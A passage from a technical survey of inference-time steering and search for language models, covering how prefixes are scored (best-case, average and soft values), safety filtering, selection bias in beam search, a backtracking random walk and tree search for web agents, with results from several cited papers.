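$$V(h) = \max_a V(ha)$$

If this holds at every length, the beginning of a text gets the score of its best ending. FaRMA also scores every token in the vocabulary in a single call. It needed 53 calls to the reward model for an average summary, whereas ARGS, PARGS and controlled decoding each needed about 600.

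### The example with endings worth 6, −6 and 4

In Rashid and colleagues' example, introduced earlier, a risky prefix leads to outcomes worth 6 or −6 with equal probability, and a steady prefix always leads to an outcome worth 4. Controlled decoding prefers the steady prefix because it scores the risky one 0, while FaRMA scores the risky one 6 and prefers it. Rashid and colleagues conclude from this example that a prefix's score should not depend on the reference model at all.

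The accuracy of the maximum depends on what happens after the program chooses the risky prefix. Suppose the very next token decides between the two endings, and the scorer can distinguish them. Steering then changes the odds of the good ending from $1:1$ to $e^{12/t}:1$. At $t = 1$, a reward of 6 is practically certain, so the maximum is an excellent forecast. At $t = 8$, the chance of a 6 is only 82%, and the average reward is 3.8, less than the steady prefix would have given.

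The example also favors using the maximum because the reference model writes the good ending half the time. If it wrote that ending only once in a thousand times and the −6 ending otherwise, the maximum would still be 6, but steering with $t = 4$ would raise the chance of the good ending to just 2%. Guided decoding still draws its tokens from the reference model, so even a developer who doesn't care about staying close to that model needs to know how it tends to continue.

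*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Feng, Kong and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that, when choosing among partial solutions, a score that records only whether a correct ending is still possible ignores how likely the model is to write it. Scoring a partial text by its best possible ending fits better when a program searches for that ending, as the tree search in *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding and colleagues) does.

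FaRMA's maximum also ranges over the whole vocabulary, so an exact version would give most prefixes nearly the same score and would steer very little. FaRMA does steer usefully, which suggests that its learned scores differ noticeably from the maximum they are meant to approximate.

### The exact score when departing from the reference model has a cost

Fine-tuning with human feedback usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference model. The penalty is there because a model optimized too far for a high score tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Much of the work on guided decoding starts from the same objective, which determines how a prefix should be scored.

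Let $q$ be any policy for writing the rest after prefix $h$. The objective is

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim q}[R(h,c)] - t\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(q/\pi)$ over the continuations that $q$ writes. It is zero if $q$ is identical to the reference model and positive otherwise. Now take the reference model's probability for each continuation, multiply it by $\exp(R/t)$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one:

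$$q^*(c \mid h) = \frac{\pi(c \mid h)\,\exp(R(h,c)/t)}{Z(h)}, \qquad Z(h) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi}\left[\exp(R(h,c)/t)\right]$$

Rearranging gives $R = t \log(q^*/\pi) + t \log Z(h)$. Substituting this into the objective, the terms with $\pi$ cancel, which leaves

$$J(q) = t \log Z(h) - t\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$$

The last term is zero when $q = q^*$ and lowers the total otherwise, so the best achievable total from $h$ is $t \log Z(h)$. This is the soft value $V_t(h)$ with the reference model as the policy.

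The rule for single tokens follows by adding up $q^*$ over all continuations that begin with token $a$:

$$q^*(a \mid h) = \pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\exp(V_t(ha)/t)}{\exp(V_t(h)/t)}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so taking logarithms gives the earlier guided-decoding total, with the soft value as the score. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out this result for language models in *Q♯* and credit it to earlier work. The result requires each token to have a deterministic effect on the text, which is true because the token is just appended.

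For the standard objective, the score has to depend on the reference model, because it must include the large penalty for reaching a good ending that the reference model rarely writes. The table shows the best result from the risky prefix for several values of $t$. The soft value is the average reward minus the penalty.

| t | Chance of the 6 | Average reward | Penalty | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
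| 1 | over 99.9% | 6.00 | 0.69 | 5.31 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 5.97 | 1.35 | 4.62 |
| 4 | 95% | 5.43 | 2.01 | 3.42 |
| 8 | 82% | 3.81 | 1.74 | 2.07 |

The steady prefix has a value of 4 at every $t$ because its ending needs no steering. The soft value of the risky prefix is $t \log \cosh(6/t)$, which equals 4 at $t \approx 2.96$. Below that $t$ the risky prefix is better, as FaRMA ranks them, and above it the steady prefix is better, as controlled decoding ranks them. At $t = 4$ the risky prefix would still get more reward (5.43 against 4), but the penalty of 2.01 is larger than the difference.

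Rashid and colleagues are still right that averaging can fail badly. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which going left always earns 0.1, while going right earns 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. The averages are 0.1 and 0.05, so controlled decoding favors going left, more strongly as $t$ shrinks, even though a strongly steered model that went right would almost always earn the 1. The soft value is higher for the right branch whenever $t$ is below about 0.73.

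The average is therefore a good substitute for the soft value only when $t$ is large. *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction* (2026) uses this substitution to steer models that gradually refine a whole sequence of tokens. It recommends the substitution especially when the parameter corresponding to $t$ is small, which is when the approximation is worst.

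When outcomes are simply right or wrong, the average and the soft value rank prefixes identically, since both rise with the chance of success $p$. They still steer differently. With outcomes of 1 and 0, exact steering multiplies a token's probability by

$$1 + p\,(e^{1/t} - 1)$$

Zhou and colleagues used $t = 0.1$, which makes the exact multiplier roughly proportional to $p$, the token's probability of leading to success. The multiplier for a token that leads to success 90% of the time is about nine times the multiplier for one that does so 10% of the time. Controlled decoding with the same $t$ multiplies by $e^{10p}$ instead, which raises that ratio to almost 3,000. For tokens with success rates of 2% and 1%, the exact ratio is 2 and controlled decoding's is 1.1. Because it averages, controlled decoding steers much too strongly where success is likely and barely at all where it is rare.

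This fits the experiments fairly well. Zhou and colleagues steered Llama models with 8 billion parameters, using a value model with 1 billion:

| Reference model and benchmark | Unsteered accuracy | Controlled decoding | Q♯ | KL, controlled decoding | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.3 | 7.1 |
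| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.7 |

Q♯ moved less than half as far from the reference model in every case. Its accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.2 points higher, and this gain may not come from the formula. Q♯ also uses a training loss suited to right-or-wrong outcomes and a second round of data collection, each of which added about 1 to 2 points in separate tests on validation problems.

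### Re-estimating the values under the steered policy

Another way to fix the average is to change whose continuations go into it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, argue that scorers trained only on the reference model's text do poorly on the better text that a steered model writes. Their method, *iterative value refinement*, works as follows:

1. Sample four responses per prompt from the reference model and score each with a reward model.
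2. Train a value function to predict the final reward from every prefix of those responses.
3. Use the value function to steer the reference model, and sample new responses from the steered model.
4. Train the value function again on the new responses, and repeat if it still helps.

After one round, this estimates the same average as controlled decoding. After the second round, it estimates the average reward when the steered model writes the rest. For the risky prefix at $t = 4$, the estimate would rise from 0 to 5.43, the average reward in the earlier table. The second estimate predicts the reward more accurately, but it leaves out the penalty, so it favors the risky prefix, which the standard objective would not.

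However, the second round can correct a prefix's score only if the steered model still writes that prefix. Liu and colleagues steer with a weight of 2, or $t = 0.5$. With that weight, if the risky prefix scores 0 and the other scores 4, the steered model chooses the risky one about once in 3,000 responses, assuming the reference model was equally likely to write either. Four samples per prompt would almost never include it, so its low score would stay uncorrected. In Q♯, the steered model writes only the beginning of each training response and the reference model finishes it. The reference model sometimes takes over at the very start, so the risky prefix keeps appearing in the data. The endings also have the right distribution for the soft value, which averages over the reference model's continuations.

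The benefit of the second round varied. Liu and colleagues measured it with a search that keeps several partial responses and extends them in blocks of tokens. On dialogue, with Llama-3-8B, the second round raised the average reward from 2.8 to 3.1. On summaries, with Llama-3.2-3B, the reward rose only from 4.25 to 4.3, so sampling several responses per prompt may have mattered more there. A third round added little on dialogue. GPT-4 judged the full method better than the unsteered dialogue model 78% of the time. The corresponding rates were 68% for VAS, 65% for FUDGE (a scorer of the controlled-decoding type) and 72% for direct preference optimization, which fine-tunes the model itself.

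*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) argues against training every prefix on the same final reward, because a good opening then gets a bad label whenever the ending is bad. With enough data, this noise averages out, as it does for rollout labels. The paper's alternative requires only that the predicted values match the final reward in aggregate. This leaves more freedom in how to divide the reward among prefixes, and ARGS scores are arbitrary because ARGS allows too much of that freedom.

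Liu and colleagues also tested whether a value function still works when the reference model changes. They trained one on responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used it to steer Llama models of three sizes. The reward rose by 11.5 points for a 1-billion model, 11.8 for the original 3-billion model and 12.8 for an 8-billion model. So although the exact score depends on the reference model, a score learned from a related model can be good enough. This weakens one practical argument for FaRMA and PARGS, that developers would have to retrain a score like controlled decoding's for every new model.

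Surprisingly, a value function trained on responses from an "uncensored" version of Llama-3 improved safety more than one trained on the ordinary model's responses. The test used jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into harmful answers. The ordinary model responded safely 92.9% of the time without a value function, 96.1% with the one trained on its own responses, and 97.5% with the one trained on the uncensored model's responses. The uncensored model went from 65.3% to 81.0% and 86.2% with the same two value functions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the uncensored model's responses were more diverse. A simpler version of this explanation is that a value function needs examples of unsafe endings, and the ordinary model rarely writes any.

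### Results across papers

The next table gives average rewards from three sets of experiments. The tasks are summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful and harmless assistant. The reward scales differ, so rewards can only be compared within a column.

| Method | Assumed ending | Summaries, GPT2-large | Summaries, Llama-3.2-1B | Dialogue, Pythia-2.8B | Summaries, Llama-3.2-3B | Dialogue, Llama-3-8B |
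|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | | −0.11 | 0.98 | 1.18 | 3.2 | |
| ARGS | text stops here | 1.57 | 1.46 | 1.41 | 3.55 | 2.1 |
| PARGS | as in the preference data | 2.36 | 1.56 | 1.63 | | |
| Controlled decoding or FUDGE | reference model continues | 0.32 | 1.15 | 1.24 | 4.05 | about 2.7 |
| VAS | reference model continues | | | | 4.15 | about 2.7 |
| FaRMA | best extension | | 2.05 | 1.80 | | |
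| Iterative value refinement | steered model continues | | | | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The GPT2 column comes from the PARGS paper, the next two from the FaRMA paper, and the last two from Liu and colleagues. In each column, the paper's own method performs best. ARGS beats controlled decoding in the first three columns and loses to it in the last two. Liu and colleagues' search ranks partial responses by the score alone, without the reference model's log-probability, so bad fragment scores might harm its results more. But ARGS also did worse in their dialogue tests with ordinary sampling, so the search can't be the whole explanation. The quality of the reward models, or how carefully each team tuned the competing methods, may matter as much as the assumption about the ending.

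Some of the differences are also small. FaRMA leads PARGS by 0.17 on dialogue, but each score has a standard error of about 0.18 and the test used only 50 prompts. Its lead of 0.49 on summaries is clearer. FaRMA took 5 minutes to generate the summaries, compared with about 30 for the other three token-by-token methods. It also roughly matched two fine-tuned models, which scored 2.05 and 2.08.

A simple alternative is to let the model finish ten responses and keep the one with the highest reward. This requires no assumption about how a response will end, but it takes ten times as much generation. Rashid and colleagues found that it did slightly worse than PARGS on summaries (2.2 against 2.36) but much better on a broader set of instructions with Zephyr-7B (1.15 against 0.21). PARGS added 47% to the computation when a small reward model steered Llama-2-7B, but more than 400% with GPT2-large,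 because the two models were closer in size.

### Filtering tokens and avoiding bad endings

Developers may want to change a model's text only when it is likely to become harmful. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to estimate the chance that the reference model would finish the response safely. Their method blocks any token that would bring this chance below a threshold $c$ and leaves the relative odds of all other tokens unchanged.

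The threshold limits how often the filter interferes with a response that would have been safe anyway. Suppose the reference model answers a prompt safely with probability $p$, and the scores are exact. Of the responses whose score falls below $c$ at some point, less than a share $c$ will still end safely, because that is what the score measures. Each needless intervention therefore comes with at least $(1-c)/c$ justified ones, and the justified ones can't exceed the share of unsafe responses, $1-p$. The filter thus disturbs at most this share of the safe responses:

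$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

For $p = 0.9$, the limit is 3% at $c = 0.2$, 11% at $c = 0.5$ and 44% at $c = 0.8$. The average under the unaided reference model is the right score here, because an intervention is needless only if the reference model would have ended safely without it. The same score is too pessimistic as a forecast of what the filtered system will write, since the filter will also block bad tokens later. Errors in learned scores can break the limit, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold using held-out safe responses.

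In one comparison, the filter raised the share of harmless responses from 84% to 93.5% on one dataset, from 76% to 93.5% on another and from 86% to 92.5% on the third. Controlled decoding reached 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5%. With random noise added to the scores, the filter still did better in 11 of 12 cases. This makes sense because an error affects a filter only if it moves a token across the threshold. But the comparison used the weakest of the five steering strengths tried for controlled decoding. It also allowed the filter to disturb up to 45%, 85% and 65% of safe responses on the three datasets, so the results are little evidence of how well a filter that rarely interferes would work.

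Other 2026 work gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. A common measure is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 10%. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) builds it into training. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) keeps the pretrained model fixed and minimizes a mixture of the average cost and the CVaR, plus the usual penalty. Once a threshold for "bad" is fixed, the mixture becomes an ordinary average with an added term for outcomes beyond the threshold. The earlier derivation then applies with the adjusted outcomes in place of $R$. That derivation isn't specific to diffusion models, so the same approach should work for text.

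Adjusting the outcomes may have little effect. If the bad ending of the risky prefix were worth −1,000 instead of −6, the steady prefix would become better at $t = 2.89$ instead of $t = 2.96$. The soft value assumes that later steering will avoid the bad ending, so it hardly matters how bad that ending is. That assumption is reasonable if the scorer will give the bad ending a lower score one token later. If it scores both endings the same, steering doesn't affect which one follows, and the risky prefix is worth −497 on average.

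Unreliable scores are therefore a better reason for pessimism than bad endings that the system can detect and avoid. *DARC* (2026) applies this kind of pessimism to finished responses. It treats disagreement over a response's quality as a sign of risk and chooses among candidates by a cautious score related to the soft value with negative $t$. Applying it to prefixes would also require estimating how much the scorer's errors could distort every later choice.

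## Searching over many partial solutions

Guided decoding writes a single text, so a bad token stays in it. A search keeps several prefixes, compares their scores and extends the most promising ones. It can recover from a bad start by switching to another prefix, but it can also discard the only prefix that would have worked. Each score still depends on an assumption about how the prefix will continue, and the search itself now strongly affects that continuation.

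*Beam search* is the simplest version. For a math problem, it works like this:

1. Have the model write K candidate first steps.
2. Score them and keep the best b.
3. Have the model write K/b next steps for each prefix that remains, which makes K candidates again.
4. Repeat until the b solutions are complete.

Beam search never goes back to a prefix it has dropped. *Monte Carlo tree search* can. It builds a tree in which each node is a prefix (or, for an agent, a state of the environment), and it repeats four operations:

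1. **Selection.** Start at the root and move down the tree, choosing at each node the option $a$ with the highest value of the formula below.
2. **Expansion.** On reaching the edge of the tree, add a new node.
3. **Simulation.** Run a rollout from the new node and score the outcome.
4. **Backup.** Use the result to update the score of every node on the path back to the root.

The selection formula is

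$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the current score of option $a$ at node $s$, $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ count the visits to the node and to the option, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is large for options with few visits, so the search keeps trying options that have done badly so far, but less and less often. Because rollouts are expensive, some recent systems for language models use a learned value function for the third operation, as *GLIDE* (2026) notes.

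### The backup rule is a continuation assumption

The *backup rule* determines how results from later nodes combine into the score of an earlier one. The usual rule is to average them. In the risky prefix from the previous section, the next token leads to an outcome worth either 6 or −6. If the search has tried each token once, the average is 0, the maximum is 6 and the minimum is −6. Using the average means assuming that whatever chose the tokens so far will keep choosing them in the same proportions. Using the maximum means assuming that the search will choose the best token, and using the minimum means assuming that an opponent will choose the worst.

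In tree search, however, the average doesn't stay at 0, because the selection formula sends more and more visits to the better token. The table shows what happens if $c$ is $\sqrt{2}$ times the gap between the best and worst outcomes:

| Visits to the risky prefix | Visits that end at −6 | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 5.9 |

The average is still an own-continuation score, but the search is now the policy that continues each prefix, and it keeps improving. With enough visits, the average approaches the best case. After only ten visits, though, the steady prefix, worth 4, would still rank above the risky one.

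The average approaches the best case only over moves that the search controls. *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026) defines the true value of a state by taking the maximum over actions and the average over chance events. The search can't find endings that the language model never generates. If a value function replaces the rollouts, the scores at the edge of the tree still depend on that function's assumption about how the behavior will continue.

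*ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025) trains a value model to predict the average reward when a fixed policy finishes a partly written program. Each value model is paired with the policy that produced its training data. The search therefore assumes that it chooses everything up to the edge of the tree and that the policy continues alone from there. The deeper the tree, the less the assumption about the policy matters.

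*A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) describes averaging as an underestimate of a node's value and the maximum as an overestimate. The average is too low because it includes visits to bad options that the search was only trying out. The paper proposes the *power mean* as a compromise: raise each option's score to the power $p$, average the results in proportion to visits, and take the $p$-th root. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $p$ grows it approaches the maximum. If the outcomes −6 and 6 become 0 and 1, the risky prefix has an average of 0.8 after ten visits and a power mean of 0.89 with $p = 2$. That corresponds to 4.7 on the original scale, enough to beat the steady prefix. (The soft value is closely related. It is the logarithm of the power mean of $e^R$, with $t = 1/p$.)

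Chess programs traditionally take the minimum value at an opponent's moves. A tree search that averages values can get almost the same result by favoring the opponent's moves that are worse for the program. Most of the visits in the table would then go to the move valued at −6, and the average after 100 visits would be −5.3.

### Exact scores can still mislead a beam search

Beam search has no backup, meaning it ranks each prefix once and can't revise the score after seeing what the search finds later. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that exact best-case scores are enough for beam search to find the best solution, even if it keeps only one prefix at a time. They give an example where it fails when the scores are exact averages.

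In a version of that example, a model writes 20 random binary digits. A string that starts with 0 gets a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and no reward otherwise. A string that starts with 1 always gets 1/512. After ten digits, the average reward is 1/1,024 for any prefix that starts with 0 and 1/512 for any prefix that starts with 1. A beam search that keeps up to 512 prefixes therefore drops every prefix starting with 0 by the tenth digit and ends with a reward of 1/512. Sampling strings with probability proportional to their reward would give an average reward of at least 1/3.

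The averages correctly predict what the model would write by itself, but they are misleading here because the search would have chosen the last ten digits and could easily have chosen zeros. The soft value can fail in the same way. If strings that start with 1 earn 1/2 instead, then at $t = 0.08$ their soft value is 0.5, compared with 0.45 for strings that start with 0, so beam search again drops the prefixes that could have earned 1.

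### The highest score is usually too high

Learned scores also contain errors, and a search tends to pick the prefixes whose errors favor them most, an effect called *selection bias*. Suppose a group of prefixes are all equally good, and the scorer's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each score is right on average, but the highest score is too high by about 1.5 points with 10 prefixes, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000.

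Using the maximum as a backup rule produces an overestimate. A tree with three levels and ten options per node has 1,000 endpoints. Taking the maximum at each level gives the same result as taking it over all 1,000 endpoints, so the root's score is 3.2 points too high even if every endpoint is equally good. An average over the same endpoints would typically be off by only 0.03.

If the prefixes are equally good, the bias doesn't lead to a worse choice, although it would matter to anyone who compares the top score with a fixed threshold. The choice does get worse when good prefixes are rare. If a single prefix is truly 2 points better than the rest, it gets the highest score 67% of the time among 10 candidates, but only 32% among 100.

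More candidates can still help, because a larger group usually contains better ones. If true quality and scoring error both have a standard deviation of 1 point, the top-scoring prefix is truly 1.1 points better than average with 10 candidates and 1.8 with 100, though its score is about twice as far above average in each case. A wider search is useful if it adds good prefixes faster than it adds bad ones that score well by chance, which depends on the problem and the scorer.

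### When more search does worse than plain sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with *repeated sampling*, in which a model writes several complete solutions independently. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B and tested them on GSM8K and MATH. The scorers were an outcome value model, which predicts the chance that a prefix will lead to the right answer, and a process reward model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was right.

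Search beat repeated sampling when each method produced one solution, but did worse when each produced many. On GSM8K, search with the process reward model started more than 20 points ahead. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, search with the outcome value model fell behind at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. The comparison favored search, since the beam search generated eight candidate steps for every prefix it kept.

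The next table shows the difference in coverage between search and repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. MATH problems have difficulty levels from 1 to 5. In the last row, the training data contained no level 5 problems.

| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
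| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With 32 solutions, search lost far more on level 5 problems than on level 1, even though it is supposed to be most useful on hard problems, where few attempts succeed. Writing more candidates per step while keeping eight prefixes didn't help either, and sometimes lowered coverage.

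To find out why, Yu and colleagues checked every selection step of the failed searches with the outcome value model. They counted a prefix as valid if at least one of several rollouts from it (4 on GSM8K, 16 on MATH) reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the search had valid prefixes at some step but dropped them all. In the rest, the model failed at some step to write any valid prefix. The search most often dropped all the valid prefixes when few of the candidates were valid, as expected from the arithmetic of selection bias.

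That definition of valid is the hard label from the discussion of reasoning steps, so it also includes flawed prefixes from which the model reached the right answer by luck. Some of the selection failures may therefore have been reasonable decisions. A lack of variety may also be part of the explanation, because the prefixes that survive a beam search often share their first steps and tend to fail together, whereas independent solutions make different mistakes.

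The attempted remedies suggest that the scores really were poor. One was to choose prefixes randomly, giving those with higher scores a better chance of being kept. On unfamiliar level 5 problems, even the setting closest to a uniform random choice kept a valid prefix 11.2 points more often than taking the top scorers did. Another was to finish each prefix with one rollout and have the same scorer rate the complete solution, which helped by 1.7 to 6.0 points. The scorer was apparently better at judging finished solutions than at predicting how unfinished ones would end.

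These models are several generations old, and the experiments didn't include larger scorers or more training data, so the crossover points probably don't apply to current systems. Coverage is also the most favorable measure for repeated sampling. It matters when something can recognize a right answer among 32 samples, such as a program that checks proofs or runs tests. If a system has to give one answer without such a check, extra samples help less.

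### How small errors multiply over a long text

Even without a search, a scorer that is nearly right about every prefix can be far off over a whole text. Let $V(h_k)$ be the exact score of the first $k$ tokens, meaning the reference model's chance of eventual success, or more generally its average of the exponentials $\exp(R/t)$. Exact steering multiplies the reference model's probability for each token by $V(h_k)/V(h_{k-1})$. Over a text of $H$ tokens, the factors cancel:

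$$\prod_{k=1}^{H} \frac{V(h_k)}{V(h_{k-1})} = \frac{V(h_H)}{V(h_0)}$$

The intermediate scores cancel, leaving only the scores of the finished text and the starting point. With errors, they no longer cancel, because the score that one step multiplies by differs from the score that the next step divides by.

Rohatgi and colleagues use an example with three equally likely tokens, a, b and c, where a text succeeds if it contains no c, so all successful texts should be equally likely. Suppose the scorer is exact except that it rates every prefix ending in a 5% too high. At each step, a then becomes 5% more likely than b. After 200 tokens, a text of only a's is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000, times as likely as a text of only b's.

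That is the most extreme pair of texts. Most texts contain a mixture, and the typical text has only two or three more a's than it should, so about 14% of the total probability ends up in the wrong place. With the same 5% error but 10,000 tokens, about 78% does. Rohatgi and colleagues show that in this example the distortion grows at least in proportion to the error times the square root of the length, until it is nearly complete.

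In another of their examples, the scorer is always one token late, giving each prefix the score that was right before its last token was added. All candidates for the next token then get the same score, so steering has no effect, even though a bad token does lower the score one step later.

Errors multiply like this only if the scores are inconsistent with one another. If a scorer's scores for finished texts are wrong, but its score for each prefix is exactly the average of those scores over the possible continuations, the factors still cancel, and the result is no more wrong than the scores of the finished texts. Most scorers are trained separately on each prefix, so this consistency isn't guaranteed.

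### A random walk that sometimes erases tokens

A late warning is useful to a program that can go back, which is the idea behind the method that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, called VGB. It treats writing as a random walk on the tree of prefixes. At each step it does the following:

1. With probability 1/2, stay at the current prefix $h$. (This is a technicality that the proof needs.)
2. Otherwise, give each one-token extension $ha$ the weight $\pi(a \mid h)\,\hat V(ha)$, where $\pi$ is the reference model and $\hat V$ the learned score.
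3. Give the option of erasing the last token the weight $\hat V(h)$.
4. Choose among these options with probability proportional to their weights.

Ordinary steering uses the same weights for extensions but never erases. If the scores are exact, the weights of the extensions add up to $V(h)$, the weight for erasing, so the walk is as likely to erase a token as to add one. If a bad token was added with a score of 0.5 and the weights of the extensions add up to only 0.1, the walk erases it on the next move with probability 0.5/0.6, or about 83%.

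The walk corrects the errors of the intermediate scores completely, for a fairly simple reason. Consider the connection between a prefix $h$ and its extension $ha$. Multiplying the weight for moving forward by the reference model's probability of $h$ gives

$$\pi(h)\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\hat V(ha) = \pi(ha)\,\hat V(ha)$$

Multiplying the weight for moving back by the probability of $ha$ gives the same number. Each connection is therefore equally strong in both directions, and in the long run the walk visits each prefix in proportion to the total strength of its connections. A finished text has only one connection, to the prefix before it, with strength $\pi(y)\hat V(y)$. If the scores of finished texts are exact, this strength is proportional to the target probability. Errors in the scores of unfinished texts then affect only how long the walk takes to reach the target distribution.

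The main theorem bounds that time, assuming that every intermediate score is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value in either direction. The walk then comes close to its long-run behavior after about $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. It may stop at an unfinished text, so the program may have to start over up to about $H$ times. A small change to the walk brings the total back to about $H^2$. For a text of 200 tokens, keeping errors from multiplying therefore takes on the order of 40,000 steps instead of 200.

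A second theorem requires the relative errors to be small only on average over texts from the target distribution and doesn't need exact final scores. Its weaker guarantee is that few of the texts that should appear become much too rare. The number of steps in this theorem grows with $H^5$, which would be about 300 billion for 200 tokens.

Small absolute errors are not enough for either result, and Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient method can give a useful guarantee from them alone. A score of 0.01 for a prefix with a true value of 0.001 is off by only 0.009, but it makes the prefix look ten times as promising as it is. This is a problem because the usual training method minimizes squared error, which mostly controls absolute errors.

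The experiments were small. On the a, b and c task with learned scores, the walk stayed closer to the target distribution than ordinary steering did, and its advantage grew with length. On balanced brackets, where every opening bracket needs a matching closing one, no baseline setting beat the walk on both accuracy and variety. Rohatgi and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-0.5B write test cases for a Python function. The walk's error on the distribution of test-case lengths was 70, against 92 for ordinary steering, and the two methods were about equal on variety and on the types of data in the tests.

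Another task, writing 32 tokens of English without the letter e, needed no learned score, only a check for whether an e had appeared, with a discount for each remaining token. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, rated the walk's text more coherent than ordinary steering's. This is plausible because ordinary steering can reach a point where every natural next word contains an e, while the walk can delete earlier tokens and try again. In all these experiments, the program stopped at the first finished text to save time, so the theorems don't strictly apply.

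### Scores that only say whether a valid ending exists

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li et al., 2025) studies a scorer that gives much less information. It returns 1 if at least one continuation of the prefix satisfies a constraint, such as balanced brackets, and 0 otherwise. This is the best-case assumption, with each full continuation scored as 1 or 0.

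With such a scorer, a program can need far fewer calls to the model. Suppose a model writes random binary digits and the only valid text is a string of $D$ zeros. Writing complete strings until one is valid takes $D \cdot 2^D$ calls on average, or about 21 million for $D = 20$. Checking every digit and immediately retrying an invalid one takes $2D$ calls on average, or 40.

However, this procedure doesn't preserve the model's distribution. Suppose a string of three binary digits is valid if it contains at least one 0. The seven valid strings should be equally likely. The scorer accepts any first two digits, since a 0 can still follow, and after 11 it forces the last digit to be 0. The string 110 therefore appears with probability 1/4, and each of the others with probability 1/8. The average would have been half as high for the prefix 11 as for the other prefixes. In longer texts, the distortion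 can be much larger.

Botta and colleagues note that many tasks need only one valid output, such as a proof or a working program. An exact best-case score is then sufficient, but computing it can be as hard as the knapsack problem, for which no fast general algorithm is known. They show that producing a valid text can be this hard even when checking a finished text is easy. Computing the exact score must then be just as hard, because an exact scorer would make it easy to produce a valid text.

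In practice, a small trained classifier detects errors in a prefix. When it finds one, the program erases the last few tokens, replaces them with the model's most likely tokens, and continues. On bracket prefixes where the model usually made a mistake, allowing up to four corrections of six tokens each raised accuracy from 33% to 92%. The gain was smaller on 10,000 prefixes of an unfamiliar kind, where four corrections of four tokens each reduced errors from 240 to 179.

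They also had CodeLlama write test cases for a Python function and counted the distinct correct ones as a share of those requested. Erasing tokens reached 71.4%, compared with 66.0% for ordinary sampling at its best settings. Using a rule-based checker that detects errors perfectly reached only 71.9%, so most of the remaining failures came from the language model. Choosing the best of two candidates for each block of text reached 68.4%, but choosing the best of eight reached only 55.9%, probably because it reduced variety and the measure counts repeated test cases only once.

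### Tree search for web and software agents

Returning to an earlier partial solution is easy in text because deleting the later tokens restores the earlier prefix exactly. But an agent that has clicked a button or edited a file also has to restore its environment.

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) tested a tree search on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated shopping sites, forums and other websites. Its agent, using GPT-4o, completed 54.6% of the tasks, compared with 19% to 37% for earlier tree-search agents using the same model. But two agents without tree search had already reached 52% and 53%.

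Their tests on a subset of 155 tasks make it possible to separate the effect of the search from the agent's other improvements:

| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Basic agent, one proposed action at a time | 47.7% |
| With better and more varied proposals, no tree search | 54.8% |
| With plain tree search added | 51.6% |
| With special handling of irreversible actions | 51.6% |
| With a better rule for choosing the next action | 58.7% |
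| With safer backtracking | 60.0% |

Plain tree search made the agent worse. The complete search added about 5 points (8 of 155 tasks) over the agent without search, and better proposals alone had added 7. About 40% of the successful runs on the full benchmark backtracked at least once.

*Plan-MCTS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches over short written plans, such as filtering results by price, instead of single clicks. Because web actions are often irreversible, it replaces random rollouts with carrying out the plan and scoring the resulting page. A language model estimates overall progress, and the score is zero if the plan failed. The agent completed 39.2% of WebArena tasks with GPT-4o. The paper describes this as state of the art, but its comparison leaves out *WebOperator*'s 54.6%.

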